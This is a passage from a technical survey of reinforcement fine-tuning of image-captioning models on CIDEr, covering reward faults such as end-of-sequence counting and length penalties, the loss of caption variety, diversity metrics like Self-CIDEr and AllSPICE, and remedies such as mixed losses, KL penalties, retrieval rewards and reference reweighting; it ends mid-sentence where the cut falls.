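Hu and colleagues did not ask everyone to adopt one setting. They proposed that papers report a short signature, a line of code-like text that records the following:

- whether the reward counts the token, and whether the n-gram frequencies do;
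- which score serves as the reward, and with what settings;
- whether the baseline is the greedy caption or an average over several samples;
- the version of the software that produced the signature.

Their software library, *SacreEOS*, generates the signature from a researcher's answers to a few questions or from the training program. Its demonstration trains a small model both ways and should produce no fragments in one case and 531 in the other. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the library cannot stop a researcher from answering the questions wrongly.

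Training on CIDEr has continued since then. *HIMEC* (2026), for example, uses SCST for captions that describe changes between satellite images. Reporting is still incomplete, as in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning*, where Liang (2025) replaced SCST with a newer algorithm and raised CIDEr from 97.6 to 100.0 but does not say how the reward treats the token. The comparison between the two runs is fair if both used the same reward. Comparisons with other people's results are less certain, because the 2.4-point gain is no larger than the effect of the token in some of Hu and colleagues' tests.

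### Repeated words when the references are long

Counting the end-of-sequence token leaves another fault in the reward, because the length penalty in CIDEr-D doesn't adjust for the length of the reference. This works for COCO, where references average 10.5 words and vary little. In *CIDEr-R*, Oliveira dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2021) tested the penalty on #PraCegoVer, a collection of Portuguese image descriptions that Instagram users wrote for people with visual impairments. Each image has one reference, and the references average 37.8 words with a standard deviation of 26.8.

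If the reference has 38 words, a good caption of 18 words keeps 0.4% of its score after the length penalty. Adding ten words, even useless ones, raises this to 25%. Repeated words earn no credit and lower the cosine similarity somewhat, but the smaller length penalty can easily outweigh that. Models trained with SCST on CIDEr-D did repeat words. One caption, in translation, began with an "aerial aerial aerial" photo of a city and later mentioned houses six times.

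Oliveira dos Santos and colleagues replaced the length penalty with two new penalties. The first depends on the difference in length relative to the reference, so the 18-word caption would keep 76% and the 28-word one 93%, and padding would gain much less. The second, a repetition penalty, lowers the score when a word occurs more or less often in the caption than in the reference. In the combined score, called CIDEr-R, the repetition penalty has four times the weight of the length penalty.

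Models trained on CIDEr-R wrote shorter captions, and those in the published examples lack the repetition. There is less evidence that these captions are better overall. On a sample of about 63,000 images from #PraCegoVer, the CIDEr-R model scored lower than the CIDEr-D model on CIDEr-D, ROUGE, METEOR and BLEU. Nobody asked people to rate the captions. In the aerial example, both models named a city that the reference caption does not mention.

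The repetition can occur even when references aren't very long. Oliveira dos Santos and colleagues built a subset of COCO that kept only the longest reference for each image and left out images whose longest reference was of middling length. The references in this subset averaged 13.7 words. A model trained on CIDEr-D wrote "a black and white cat sitting in a mirror looking in a mirror", while one trained on CIDEr-R wrote "a cat sitting in front of a mirror". On the full COCO data with all five references, training on CIDEr-R lowered both CIDEr-D and SPICE, so there was little reason to switch.

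With still longer references, CIDEr stops being useful even as a measure. In *The Devil is in the EOS*, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025) tested three models that wrote 10 to 12 words per image on a dataset whose references average 136 words, and all three scored 0.00. They attribute the zeros to the large number of n-grams that can fail to match. But if their version of the score includes CIDEr-D's length penalty, a gap of more than 120 words would produce a zero even if every n-gram in the captions matched.

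The paper's title refers to a different problem with the end-of-sequence token. Cross-entropy training on short captions makes models stop early, so Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva trained them to give the token a lower probability, which lengthened their captions.

### Complete sentences with less in them

Fragments and repeated words come from specific errors in the reward, and correcting the reward largely removes them. The loss of vocabulary is harder to correct because it also affects complete, grammatical captions. In the earlier example of the dog on the beach, adding the accurate word "shaggy" lowered a caption's score by a third. Counting the end-of-sequence token would not reverse this, because both versions of the caption end in "on a beach", as all three references do, and so get the same matches at the end.

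Rennie and colleagues' supplement has an example from models trained with the token in the reward. For a photograph of a man, four of the five best captions from the cross-entropy attention ensemble mentioned his red shirt. After SCST, none of the five mentioned the shirt or any colour. All five were complete sentences, such as "a man standing in front of a tv". Rennie and colleagues still considered the captions after SCST more accurate and more detailed for this photograph.

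Guo and colleagues also counted how many captions did not occur word for word in the training data. The share was 59% for ordinary SCST and 78% for the model with the four-word constraint. A caption with a bad ending is almost always new in this sense. If they counted the captions as written, more than 41% of the complete captions from ordinary SCST must have been copies of training captions.

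## Measuring the lost variety, 2017 to 2020

Guo and colleagues' count of copied captions measures only one kind of variety. Researchers have used the word "diversity" for at least three properties of a model's captions:

- Output vocabulary is the number of different words a model uses across a whole test set.
- Within-image diversity is how much several captions sampled for the same image differ from one another.
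- Novelty is the share of captions that do not occur word for word in the training data.

The usual scores measure none of these. Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*, reviewed 314 papers and found that the vast majority used only BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE. A paper could therefore report higher scores without showing that variety had fallen.

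### How varied people's captions are

Shetty, Rohrbach and colleagues (2017), in *Speaking the Same Language*, measured all three properties on the usual 5,000 test images. They measured within-image diversity with mBLEU, which scores each caption with BLEU against the other captions of the same image and averages the results. A high score means the captions nearly repeat one another.

The table shows their figures for people and for a cross-entropy model with beam search. The last two rows come from Luo and Shakhnarovich, who sampled from a similar model at different temperatures. Each row covers five captions per image.

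| Captions from | Different words | mBLEU-4 | Novel captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7,253 | 0.20 | 95% |
| Cross-entropy model, beam search | 1,085 | 0.78 | 44% |
| Cross-entropy model, temperature 0.33 | 1,219 | 0.65 | 58% |
| Cross-entropy model, temperature 0.8 | 3,206 | 0.21 | 94% |

Cross-entropy models already used far fewer distinct words than people did, so CIDEr training explains only part of the gap. At a temperature of 0.8, the model scored about the same as people on mBLEU and novelty with less than half as many distinct words, since a small vocabulary can be combined in many ways.

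*Measuring the Diversity of Automatic Image Descriptions* (Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2018) compared nine published systems on COCO's larger official validation set. Sets of human captions, with one caption per image, contained 9,200 different words on average, while the systems used between 598 and 2,611. Larger collections contain more different words, so these counts are only comparable with counts from the same number of captions. None of the nine systems used CIDEr as a reward.

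Across the nine systems, the rank correlation between vocabulary size and novelty was 0.43. The system by Vinyals and colleagues had the highest share of novel captions, 90.5%, but used just 953 words. That share is surprising because Vinyals and colleagues had reported that at least 60% of their best captions were copies. The two teams may have prepared the text differently, which would mean that the novelty measure is quite sensitive to such choices.

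Van Miltenburg and colleagues also measured vocabulary coverage. They took all words that occur in both the training and validation captions and calculated the share that each system used at least once. The systems covered between 5% and 20%. None of them used "elderly", which occurs 253 times in the training captions, or "toast", which occurs 237 times.

Coverage counts a word even if the system uses it only once and for the wrong image. A second metric, local recall, measures whether a system uses the right words for each image. When all five reference captions contained the same content word, the systems used it in 65% to 80% of cases. The systems with the largest vocabularies did no better on this metric than the others.

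### Novel captions with few words

Novelty and vocabulary also diverged in models trained with reinforcement learning. Li and Chen (2020), in *Learning Compact Reward for Image Captioning*, trained the same captioning model with cross-entropy and with SCST. They tested it on the usual split of COCO and on a harder one, in which objects appear in combinations that are less common in the training images. They defined vocabulary coverage as the number of different words in the model's captions divided by the number in the reference captions.

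| | Coverage, usual split | Novel, usual split | Coverage, harder split | Novel, harder split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy training | 12.4% | 49.7% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| SCST | 11.4% | 88.5% | 12.7% | 87.3% |

Novelty rose by 39 points on the usual split while coverage fell by one point. Li and Chen conclude that the model rearranges frequent words and phrases such as "in a" and "of a" into sentences that only look new. Sentence fragments, which nearly always count as novel, probably explain much of the rise. Three of the eight SCST captions in their main sets of examples end in a bare "a", as in "a cat sitting on top of a table with a". In a separate test, workers picked the best of five models' captions for each of 500 images, choosing the SCST caption 8.7% of the time and the cross-entropy caption 16.1%.

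These figures are weak evidence that reinforcement fine-tuning shrinks the vocabulary, because coverage was about equally low before fine-tuning and rose slightly on the harder split. Which score served as the reward is also unclear, since the paper mentions SPICE in one place and CIDEr in another. Coverage is low partly because the model's one caption per image is compared with five human captions. By Shetty and colleagues' counts, a single human caption per image would reach about 46%.

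*Goal-driven text descriptions for images* (2021), a thesis, provides clearer evidence of a loss. It counts how many different captions a model gives to 5,000 validation images. A model with attention wrote 2,982 different captions after cross-entropy training and 2,640 after CIDEr training. For a simpler model without attention, the number fell from 2,700 to 2,242. The cross-entropy models had trained for as many epochs as the CIDEr models, so longer training does not explain the difference.

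The thesis also breaks SPICE down by type of content. After CIDEr training, the score for colours fell by 38% in both models, and the score for sizes fell by about as much. The models probably mentioned colours less often, as with the man's red shirt in Rennie and colleagues' example. The score for objects and the overall SPICE score rose slightly. The attention model's score for counting objects, another kind of detail, tripled.

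### Self-CIDEr

Wang and Chan (2019), in *Describing like Humans*, wanted a better measure of within-image diversity than mBLEU. They give the example of three captions that read "zebras grazing grass", "grazing grass" and "zebras grazing". This set has the same mBLEU as three copies of "zebras grazing", because every phrase in one caption also occurs somewhere in the other two. Their own measure, Self-CIDEr, compares captions in pairs:

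1. Take $m$ captions of one image and compute the CIDEr similarity of every pair, on a scale from 0 to 1. The results form an $m \times m$ matrix $K$ with ones on its diagonal.
2. Compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_m$ of $K$, which always add up to $m$. They show how the captions spread over independent "topics". If all captions are identical, the first eigenvalue is $m$ and the rest are 0. If no two captions share a weighted n-gram, every eigenvalue is 1.
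3. Compute the share of the largest topic, $r = \sqrt{\lambda_1} \,/\, \sum_i \sqrt{\lambda_i}$, which lies between $1/m$ and 1.
4. Take the logarithm to base $m$ and reverse its sign. The result, $-\log_m r$, is 0 for identical captions and 1 for captions with nothing in common.

Suppose a model samples three captions for the photograph of the dog: "a dog on a beach" twice and "a wet dog on a beach" once. With the word weights from the earlier example, the similarity of the two different sentences is 0.60, so

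$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0.6 \\ 1 & 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 2.48, 0.52 and 0, and their square roots are 1.58, 0.72 and 0. The largest topic's share is $r = 1.58 / 2.30 = 0.69$, so Self-CIDEr is $-\log_3 0.69 = 0.34$. If the third caption shared nothing with the other two, the eigenvalues would be 2, 1 and 0, and the score would rise to 0.49.

To test the measure, Wang and Chan showed workers nine sets of captions for each of 100 images, one set written by people and eight by models. Three workers rated the diversity of each set from 0 to 1. Self-CIDEr correlated with the average ratings at 0.616, compared with 0.585 for a version of mBLEU that averages over n-grams of one to four words. The improvement is small, and both correlations are moderate.

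Wang and Chan were mainly interested in differences in meaning, but Self-CIDEr also increases with differences in wording. In one of their examples, "a group of people are playing football on a grass covered field" becomes "a couple of boys are playing soccer" on the same field. They treat the captions as equivalent in meaning, yet the CIDEr similarity is only 0.26, which would give the pair a Self-CIDEr of 0.82. This problem could not show up in the ratings, because workers were instructed to count different words and sentence structures as diversity too.

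Self-CIDEr also does not depend on the image, so a set of unrelated false captions can get a perfect score. Random samples from two cross-entropy models scored higher than the captions people wrote.

### Variety plotted against accuracy

Because of this weakness, Wang and Chan plotted diversity together with accuracy. They generated ten captions for each of the 5,000 test images with a range of models, including two of Rennie and colleagues' models before and after CIDEr training. They measured accuracy as the average CIDEr score of the ten captions. To measure human accuracy, they scored each reference caption against the other references for the same image.

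They report that CIDEr training "drastically" reduced the vocabulary, but they show the vocabulary sizes only in a chart. Exact counts appeared in 2022. The human captions had the largest vocabulary, even though there were only 25,000 of them, compared with 50,000 from each model.

On the plot, random samples from the cross-entropy models were about as diverse as human captions or more so, but their accuracy was poor. The CIDEr-trained models had high accuracy but very low diversity, and their ten captions for an image were almost always the same. In a follow-up paper, *Towards Diverse and Accurate Image Captions via Reinforcing Determinantal Point Process* (2019), Wang and Chan reported a Self-CIDEr of about 0.2 for samples from an SCST model. A set with seven copies of one sentence and three of an unrelated one would score 0.22.

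Human captions were far more diverse than those of the CIDEr-trained models. They score lower than the best models on CIDEr, as they did in the 2015 challenge, but a lower position on the accuracy axis does not necessarily mean they are less accurate. Shi, Li and Wang (2021) suggested that inaccurate reference captions may be partly responsible for the lower scores, but correct captions can also differ in what they mention.

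The plot led Wang and Chan to train models on a mixture of cross-entropy and the CIDEr reward, which produced results between those of training on either one alone. But the plot didn't show whether the two original kinds of model differed in quality. Lowering the temperature of a cross-entropy model also makes its captions more accurate and less varied, and CIDEr training might simply have had the same effect.

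### Can decoding restore the variety?

Luo and Shakhnarovich kept each trained model fixed and varied the decoding to test whether CIDEr training only concentrates probability on words that were already most likely. If so, a higher temperature should undo the change, and the models trained with and without CIDEr would trace the same curve on a plot of diversity against accuracy.

Luo and Shakhnarovich had reason to suspect that temperature affected variety. Shetty and colleagues had proposed adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell machine captions from human ones, and reported much more variety than with cross-entropy training. However, their cross-entropy baseline used a temperature of one third. When Luo and Shakhnarovich raised the temperature of a similar cross-entropy model to 0.8, it produced 3,206 different words, compared with 2,671 for the adversarial model,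 and had a slightly higher METEOR score.

For the main comparison, they trained a model with attention on cross-entropy, fine-tuned a copy on CIDEr, and generated five captions per image from each. In addition to temperature and ordinary beam search, they tried three methods:

- Top-K sampling draws the next word only from the $K$ most probable words.
- Nucleus sampling, or top-p, draws only from a small group of the most probable words whose probabilities add up to $p$.
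- Diverse beam search develops several groups of partial captions at once and penalises a group for choosing the same words as the others.

Luo and Shakhnarovich also proposed AllSPICE, which scores the quality of a whole set of captions. Earlier researchers had often used the "oracle" score, the score of the best caption in the set. But that score does not fall if the other captions are wrong, and it tends to rise with the number of captions because there are more chances of a good match. Ordinary SPICE compares a graph of one caption's content with a combined graph of all the reference captions. AllSPICE combines the graphs of all the generated captions too before making the comparison. The result is an F-score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the generated graph found in the reference graph) and recall (the share of the reference graph found in the generated graph).

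Suppose the reference graph has six items. Five copies of "a dog on a beach" score the same as one copy. They give three correct items (the dog, the beach and the relation between them), so precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and AllSPICE is 0.67. If one of the captions adds that the dog is wet, which is also in the references, recall rises to 0.67 and the score to 0.80. If another caption then adds a cat that isn't there, precision falls to 0.80 and the score to 0.73.

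A paper on spoken image captions, *Text-Free Image-to-Speech Synthesis Using Learned Segmental Units* (2020), proposed the same calculation under the name M-SPICE. The paper proposed it because beam search and random sampling had similar SPICE scores, even though sampling produced a much larger vocabulary.

AllSPICE has the same faults as SPICE, including that it does not check grammar, and it counts a true detail as an error if no reference mentions it. The score also tends to fall as the number of captions grows, because an extra caption is more likely to add an error than a new correct detail. Because AllSPICE scores each image separately, a model can do well with a small vocabulary.

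Raising the temperature made the CIDEr-trained model's captions more varied, but with every decoding method the model had a worse trade-off between diversity and accuracy than the cross-entropy model. Luo and Shakhnarovich found the same pattern on Flickr30k, another dataset of photographs with human captions. Changing the decoding settings therefore could not undo the effect of CIDEr training, and the model from before the fine-tuning was the better choice for captions that were both varied and accurate.

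The usual test of one caption per image would not show this disadvantage. On that test, the CIDEr-trained model scored higher on CIDEr, 121.1 to 110.9, and slightly higher on SPICE. The decoding study has no human ratings of the captions and no vocabulary counts for the CIDEr-trained model, so its result concerns only variety among captions for the same image.

Luo and Shakhnarovich suspect that CIDEr training makes the next-word distribution very peaked and leaves a noisy tail of unsuitable words. Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.98 and spreads the remaining 0.02 evenly over 1,000 words that don't fit. It almost always writes "dog" at a temperature of 1, but at a temperature of 2 the probability of "dog" drops to 0.18, and the model picks an unsuitable word more than four times out of five. Raising the temperature helps only if the next most probable words are good alternatives.

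Top-K sampling, which removes the tail of unlikely words, worked best of the sampling methods for the CIDEr-trained model, but its results were still worse than those of the cross-entropy model.

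## First remedies: mixed losses and rewards for distinctive captions, 2018 to 2021

Because changing the decoding settings could not restore the lost variety, researchers changed the training objective. Some added a term that keeps the model from putting nearly all its probability on one caption. Others changed the reward so that more detailed captions scored higher.

### Keeping the cross-entropy loss

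The simplest remedy is to keep training on human captions during reinforcement fine-tuning. Wang and Chan minimised

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(c^* \mid I) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_\theta}[r(c)],$$

where $c^*$ is a human caption of the image $I$ and $r(c)$ is the CIDEr reward. A weight $\lambda$ of 0 gives cross-entropy training, and a very large one gives almost pure CIDEr training.

They trained two of Rennie and colleagues' models with weights from 0 to 20 and placed the results on their plot of diversity against accuracy. Larger weights gave higher accuracy and lower diversity, and a weight of 5 came closest to the human captions.

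In their explanation, a model trained only with cross-entropy spreads its probability too widely, so sampling sometimes picks a wrong word. The CIDEr term lowers the probability of words that do not help the score. The cross-entropy term keeps the model from concentrating on a single caption, because its loss grows without limit as the probability of a human caption approaches zero.

Wang and Chan show the results of the sweep only as a chart, but they print scores for example images. For a photograph of a woman playing a video game, they sampled ten captions from each version of the attention model. The table gives the Self-CIDEr diversity and the average CIDEr score of those captions:

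| Training | Self-CIDEr | Average CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0.91 | 72 |
| Mixed, λ = 5 | 0.81 | 94 |
| Mixed, λ = 10 | 0.51 | 121 |
| Mixed, λ = 20 | 0.31 | 148 |
| CIDEr only | 0.27 | 130 |

The five human captions had a Self-CIDEr of 0.85, so the captions from the model with a weight of 5 were about as diverse by this measure. But they included "a girl playing a wii for her wii" and "a woman playing a game remote in no room". Nonsense also raises Self-CIDEr, so being close to the human captions on this plot is weak evidence of quality.

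The weight hardly affected scores on the usual test of one caption per image. In their follow-up paper, Wang and Chan report CIDEr scores of 117.2, 117.4 and 117.3 for weights of 5, 10 and 20 with beam search. A researcher could therefore choose the most varied of the three models with almost no drop in the benchmark score.

The mixed loss adds little computation, since cross-entropy takes much less to compute than sampling and scoring captions. Its main limitation is that it only offers a compromise between CIDEr training and cross-entropy training, and models trained with cross-entropy alone already used far fewer different words than people.

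### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

Two other terms also discourage a peaked distribution. An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_\theta}[r(c)] - \alpha \sum_c p_\theta(c) \log p_\theta(c).$$

The other is the penalty for drift now used in fine-tuning language models, called a KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here the starting model $p_0$ is the model after cross-entropy training:

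$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_\theta}[r(c)] - \beta \sum_c p_\theta(c) \log \frac{p_\theta(c)}{p_0(c)}.$$

If the model could represent any distribution, the best solution under the KL penalty would have a simple form. Setting the derivative with respect to each caption's probability to a constant $\mu$, because the probabilities must add up to 1, gives $r(c) - \beta \log \frac{p(c)}{p_0(c)} - \beta = \mu$, and therefore

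$$p^*(c) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(c)\, e^{r(c)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two captions with the same reward keep the odds they had after cross-entropy training. If one scores higher, its odds against the other grow by a factor of $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. Without the penalty, the best solution is to put all the probability on the highest-scoring caption.

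In the beach example, "a dog on a beach" scored 5.0 and "a wet shaggy dog on a beach" scored 3.7. Training multiplies the odds in favour of the plain caption by 3.7 with $\beta = 1$ and by more than 400,000 with $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty limits how closely the model follows the score, but training still shifts the odds toward the plain caption.

The entropy bonus leads to the same formula without $p_0(c)$. This is a serious drawback in captioning because the bonus favours all word sequences equally, and nonsensical ones vastly outnumber sensible captions. A KL penalty avoids this because the starting model already gives nonsense a low probability.

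The mixed loss protects less likely captions more strongly than a KL penalty does. If people use two captions equally often, and the captions score 1.2 and 1.0, the mixed loss is lowest when the higher-scoring caption has a probability of 71% at $\lambda = 5$ and 89% at $\lambda = 20$. A KL penalty of equivalent strength ($\beta = 1/\lambda$), starting from equal probabilities, gives 73% and 98%.

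*Read, Highlight and Summarize* (Ambati, Bandyopadhyay and Mitra, 2019) added an entropy bonus to self-critical training, but for summarising news articles. The ROUGE-1 score, which counts single words shared with a reference summary, rose from 38.3 after supervised training to 39.4. The paper did not report a run without the bonus or measure variety, so the result is weak evidence of what the bonus contributed.

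In captioning, Li and Chen used an objective with a similar term. They added the negative logarithm of each word's probability to its reward, and the average of this added term is the entropy. The reward came from a second network trained to recognise human captions, so the experiment doesn't show what an entropy bonus would do in CIDEr training. Li and Chen expected their model to settle on a few kinds of caption even with this term, so they added human captions to the loss to prevent it.

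### Rewards for telling images apart

Regularisation leaves the CIDEr reward unchanged, so a true detail that no reference mentions still scores low. A retrieval reward scores captions by whether a separate model can match them to the right image, so a detail can help even if no reference contains it.

Luo, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions*, first trained a retrieval model on human captions. It turns images and captions into vectors, and the cosine $s(I, c)$ between two vectors measures how well a caption fits an image. They then kept this model fixed and used it to train a captioning model in batches of 128 images. For a sampled caption $c$ of image $I$, the loss is

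$$L_{\text{con}}(c, I) = \max_{c'}\,[0.2 + s(I, c') - s(I, c)]_+ + \max_{I'}\,[0.2 + s(I', c) - s(I, c)]_+.$$

Here $c'$ ranges over the captions sampled for the other images in the batch, $I'$ ranges over those images, and $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The loss is zero only if the caption fits its own image better than any other image by at least 0.2, and the image also fits its own caption better than any other caption by that margin. The full reward is

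$$R(c, I) = \text{CIDEr}(c) - \lambda\, L_{\text{con}}(c, I).$$

Suppose a caption has a similarity of 0.50 with its own image and 0.45 with another image in the batch, and the closest other caption has a similarity of 0.35 with the first image. The other caption adds 0.05 to the loss and the other image adds 0.15, for a total of 0.20. If an added detail lowers the caption's similarity with the other image to 0.25 and changes nothing else, the other image adds nothing and the loss falls to 0.05.

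The table shows the attention model's results on 5,000 validation images. The last two columns give the colour and size components of SPICE.

| Training | Different captions | CIDEr | Colour | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2,982 | 110.8 | 11.8 | 3.7 |
| CIDEr only | 2,640 | 113.3 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| CIDEr + retrieval, λ = 1 | 3,235 | 114.1 | 9.3 | 2.6 |
| CIDEr + retrieval, λ = 5 | 4,089 | 110.3 | 12.0 | 2.5 |
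| CIDEr + retrieval, λ = 10 | 4,471 | 105.5 | 12.9 | 2.5 |

Giving the retrieval term a weight of 1 produced more varied captions than cross-entropy training and raised CIDEr slightly. The rise surprised Luo and colleagues, since the retrieval term pulls training away from CIDEr. They presume the term helped training escape a poor solution. Larger weights brought colours back into the captions but lowered CIDEr, and the score for sizes hardly recovered at any weight.

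The researchers also had people judge captions for 1,000 images. Five workers saw each caption with its own image and a similar one, and chose the image that fitted better. A caption counted as successful if at least four of the five chose correctly, which would happen 19% of the time by guessing. The success rate was 59.1% after cross-entropy training and 56.0% after CIDEr training. The retrieval reward raised it to 61.7% with a weight of 1 and 64.6% with a weight of 10. Human captions reached 82.4%.

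The retrieval model ranked the captions differently, picking the right image for 74.3% of the human captions and 79.8% of the captions from the model with a weight of 10. A second retrieval model, which was not used in training, gave almost the same result. Luo and colleagues took this agreement as evidence against overfitting, but the second model had the same design as the first and could share its weaknesses. People found the human captions far more useful, so a high retrieval score partly reflects features that help the retrieval model but not a human reader.

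Repetition is probably one such feature. With a weight of 10, one caption began "a sunset of a sunset with a sunset" and continued in the same way, and another described a clock tower "at night at night". Wang and Chan saw the same effect at high retrieval weights and suggest that it occurs because distinctive words are important for retrieval. The retrieval loss does not penalise bad grammar directly, so only the CIDEr term discourages such sentences, and it has too little influence when the retrieval weight is high.

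Luo and colleagues also tried combining the retrieval loss with cross-entropy instead of CIDEr, but found this hard to train. The model seemed stuck when the retrieval loss had a small weight, and its captions abruptly became less fluent when the weight was larger.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) independently developed a similar reward in *Show, Tell and Discriminate*. Their reward compares each caption with the other images in the batch but not with the other captions. This comparison needs no reference captions, so they could also train on uncaptioned images, using the retrieval reward alone. They report that these images improved the captions further.

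The comparison images affect how much detail the reward encourages. In *On Distinctive Image Captioning via Comparing and Reweighting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) object that random images are too easy to tell apart. If a batch contains only one living room, "a living room with a couch and a table" is specific enough to identify it.

Liu and colleagues had partly dealt with this by selecting harder images from the uncaptioned set. For each captioned image, they took one of its reference captions, ranked the uncaptioned images by how well they matched it, and drew some from a chosen range of ranks. They skipped the top-ranked images because the caption often fitted those too, and training a model to distinguish two images that the same sentence describes correctly gives it a misleading signal.

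### Giving more weight to detailed references

Another way to encourage detail is to change how much each reference caption counts. With equal weights, wording that matches most references is the safest choice. If the detailed references count for more, a caption that matches them can score well even if it differs from the rest.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Compare and Reweight*, measured how generic a caption is with a score called CIDErBtw (between-set CIDEr). They used a retrieval model to find the five most similar images for each image. CIDErBtw is the average CIDEr similarity between a caption and the 25 reference captions of those images, so a lower score means a more distinctive caption. If $v_i$ is the CIDErBtw score of reference $c_i$, its weight is

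$$w_i = 1.5 - \alpha_w \frac{v_i}{\max_j v_j},$$

with $\alpha_w$ between 0.25 and 1.25. The same weights apply in cross-entropy training and in the reward for a sampled caption $c$:

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \text{CIDEr}(c, c_i) - \alpha_r\, \text{CIDErBtw}(c).$$

The last term is optional and directly penalises captions that would also suit the similar images.

For one photograph, the caption "A living room with wooden floors and furniture" had a CIDErBtw score of 73.0, and "The large room has a wooden table with chairs and a couch" had a score of 40.2. With $\alpha_w = 1.25$, the first would get a weight of 0.25 and the second 0.81. A standard Transformer trained with SCST generated the same caption, "A living room with a couch and a table", for this photograph and a similar one.

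The three references for the dog on the beach show how the weights change which captions are safe for the model to write. Suppose "a dog stands on a beach" and "a dog runs on a beach" each have a CIDErBtw score of 60, and "a wet dog on a beach" has a score of 30. With $\alpha_w = 1.25$, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.875.

| Caption | Equal weights | CIDErBtw weights |
|---|---|---|
| "a dog on a beach" | 0.51 | 0.25 |
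| "a wet dog on a beach" | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| "a wet shaggy dog on a beach" | 0.37 | 0.21 |

The advantage of adding "wet" grows from 8% to 38%, because the generic references, which lack the word, now carry less weight. Adding "shaggy" still lowers the score because no reference contains it. Reweighting can therefore restore only details that at least one person mentioned.

Wang and colleagues trained four models with and without the weights. The table gives R@1, the share of captions for which a retrieval model ranked the right image first:

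| Model | Cross-entropy | SCST | SCST with CIDErBtw weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no attention | 15.4 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| Attention (Att2in) | 17.4 | 16.0 | 16.8 |
| Attention (UpDown) | 20.1 | 18.5 | 19.7 |
| Transformer | 21.5 | 23.4 | 24.5 |

SCST made captions less distinctive in the first three models, and reweighting recovered only part of the loss. In the Transformer, however, SCST raised R@1. Reweighting also raised CIDEr in all four models, from 125.1 to 128.1 for the Transformer. Adding the CIDErBtw penalty to the Transformer's reward raised R@1 further, to 26.5, and lowered CIDEr slightly, to 127.8.

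In a test, 20 people matched captions to images, choosing between each caption's own image and a similar one. They chose correctly 75.2% of the time with the ordinary Transformer's captions and 79.6% with the reweighted model's. When they compared the two models' captions directly, they chose the reweighted model's as more distinctive in 72% of cases and as more accurate in 63%. The extra detail also brought some errors, such as a caption that placed a train under a bridge when it was not.

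Once the similar images are known, the method takes little computation because the weights need to be computed only one time. The penalty takes more because it compares every sampled caption with 25 additional references.

Shi, Liu and Zhu (2021), in *Enhancing Descriptive Image Captioning with Natural Language Inference*, calculated weights from an image's own references, without looking at other images. Their method relies on entailment: if "a wet dog runs on a beach" is true, "a dog is on a beach" must also be true, but not the other way round. The more detailed caption usually entails the less detailed one. They calculated the weights in three steps:

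1. A language model judges, for every ordered pair of references, whether one entails the other.
2. If the entailment holds in only one direction, the program draws an arrow from the less detailed caption to the more detailed one.
3. PageRank, an algorithm originally used to rank web pages by their links, gives each caption a score according to the arrows that lead to it. The scores, scaled to add up to 1, are the weights $q_i$.

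The reward is then $\sum_i q_i\, \text{CIDEr}(c, c_i)$. Cross-entropy training samples each reference $c_i$ with probability $q_i$, so the model trains on detailed captions more often.

To test the idea behind the method, Shi and colleagues had people compare 500 pairs of references. For 208 pairs, most raters judged one caption more detailed, and in 164 of these (79%) the more detailed caption entailed the other. They also ran PageRank on a graph based on shared words instead of entailment, but this did not improve the captions. The gain therefore seems to come from identifying the detailed references, not just from weighting references unequally.

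For an attention model trained on CIDEr, the weights raised CIDEr from 117.4 to 120.1 and R@1 from 40.8 to 44.9. These R@1 values are much higher than those of Wang and colleagues, partly because Shi and colleagues used a different retrieval model and searched only 1,000 images. Even with the weights, CIDEr training reduced distinctiveness, lowering R@1 from 48.2 after cross-entropy training to 44.9 after reinforcement fine-tuning.

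Shi and colleagues also applied their weights to the model with Luo and colleagues' retrieval reward, at a retrieval weight of 1. Three people rated captions for 100 images from 1 to 5:

| Training | Fluency | Descriptiveness | Fidelity to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 3.90 | 2.53 | 3.46 |
| CIDEr with entailment weights | 3.91 | 2.86 | 3.50 |
| CIDEr + retrieval | 3.52 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| CIDEr + retrieval, with entailment weights | 3.49 | 3.30 | 3.31 |

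The retrieval reward made captions more descriptive than entailment weighting did, but raters found them less fluent and less faithful to the image. This happened even though the reward was given the same weight that had improved automatic scores in Luo and colleagues' tests. Entailment weighting gave a smaller improvement without reducing fluency or faithfulness. The two methods worked together because they act on different parts of the reward.

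Entailment weighting can still favour details that many images share. "A living room with a couch and a table" entails "a living room", so the longer caption would get more weight even though it fits many living rooms. CIDErBtw would give it a lower weight if similar images had similar references.

### Rewarding a set of captions

All the rewards so far score one sampled caption of an image at a time, so a model can get the highest reward by giving the same good caption every time. In a follow-up paper, Wang and Chan proposed a reward for a whole set of captions of the same image. It is based on the determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets whose members are both good and different from one another.

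For $m$ sampled captions, let $q_i$ be the CIDEr score of caption $i$ against the references and $s_{ij}$ the CIDEr similarity between captions $i$ and $j$. These form a matrix with entries

$$L_{ij} = q_i\, s_{ij}\, q_j,$$

and the model assigns the set a probability proportional to the determinant of this matrix. For two captions, the determinant is $q_1^2 q_2^2 (1 - s_{12}^2)$. It grows with the quality of each caption and is zero if they are identical.

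Wang and Chan did not use the determinant itself as the reward. They used the derivative of its logarithm to find out whether each entry of the matrix should increase or decrease, and rewarded changes in that direction. For two captions, apart from factors for their probabilities, this reward is

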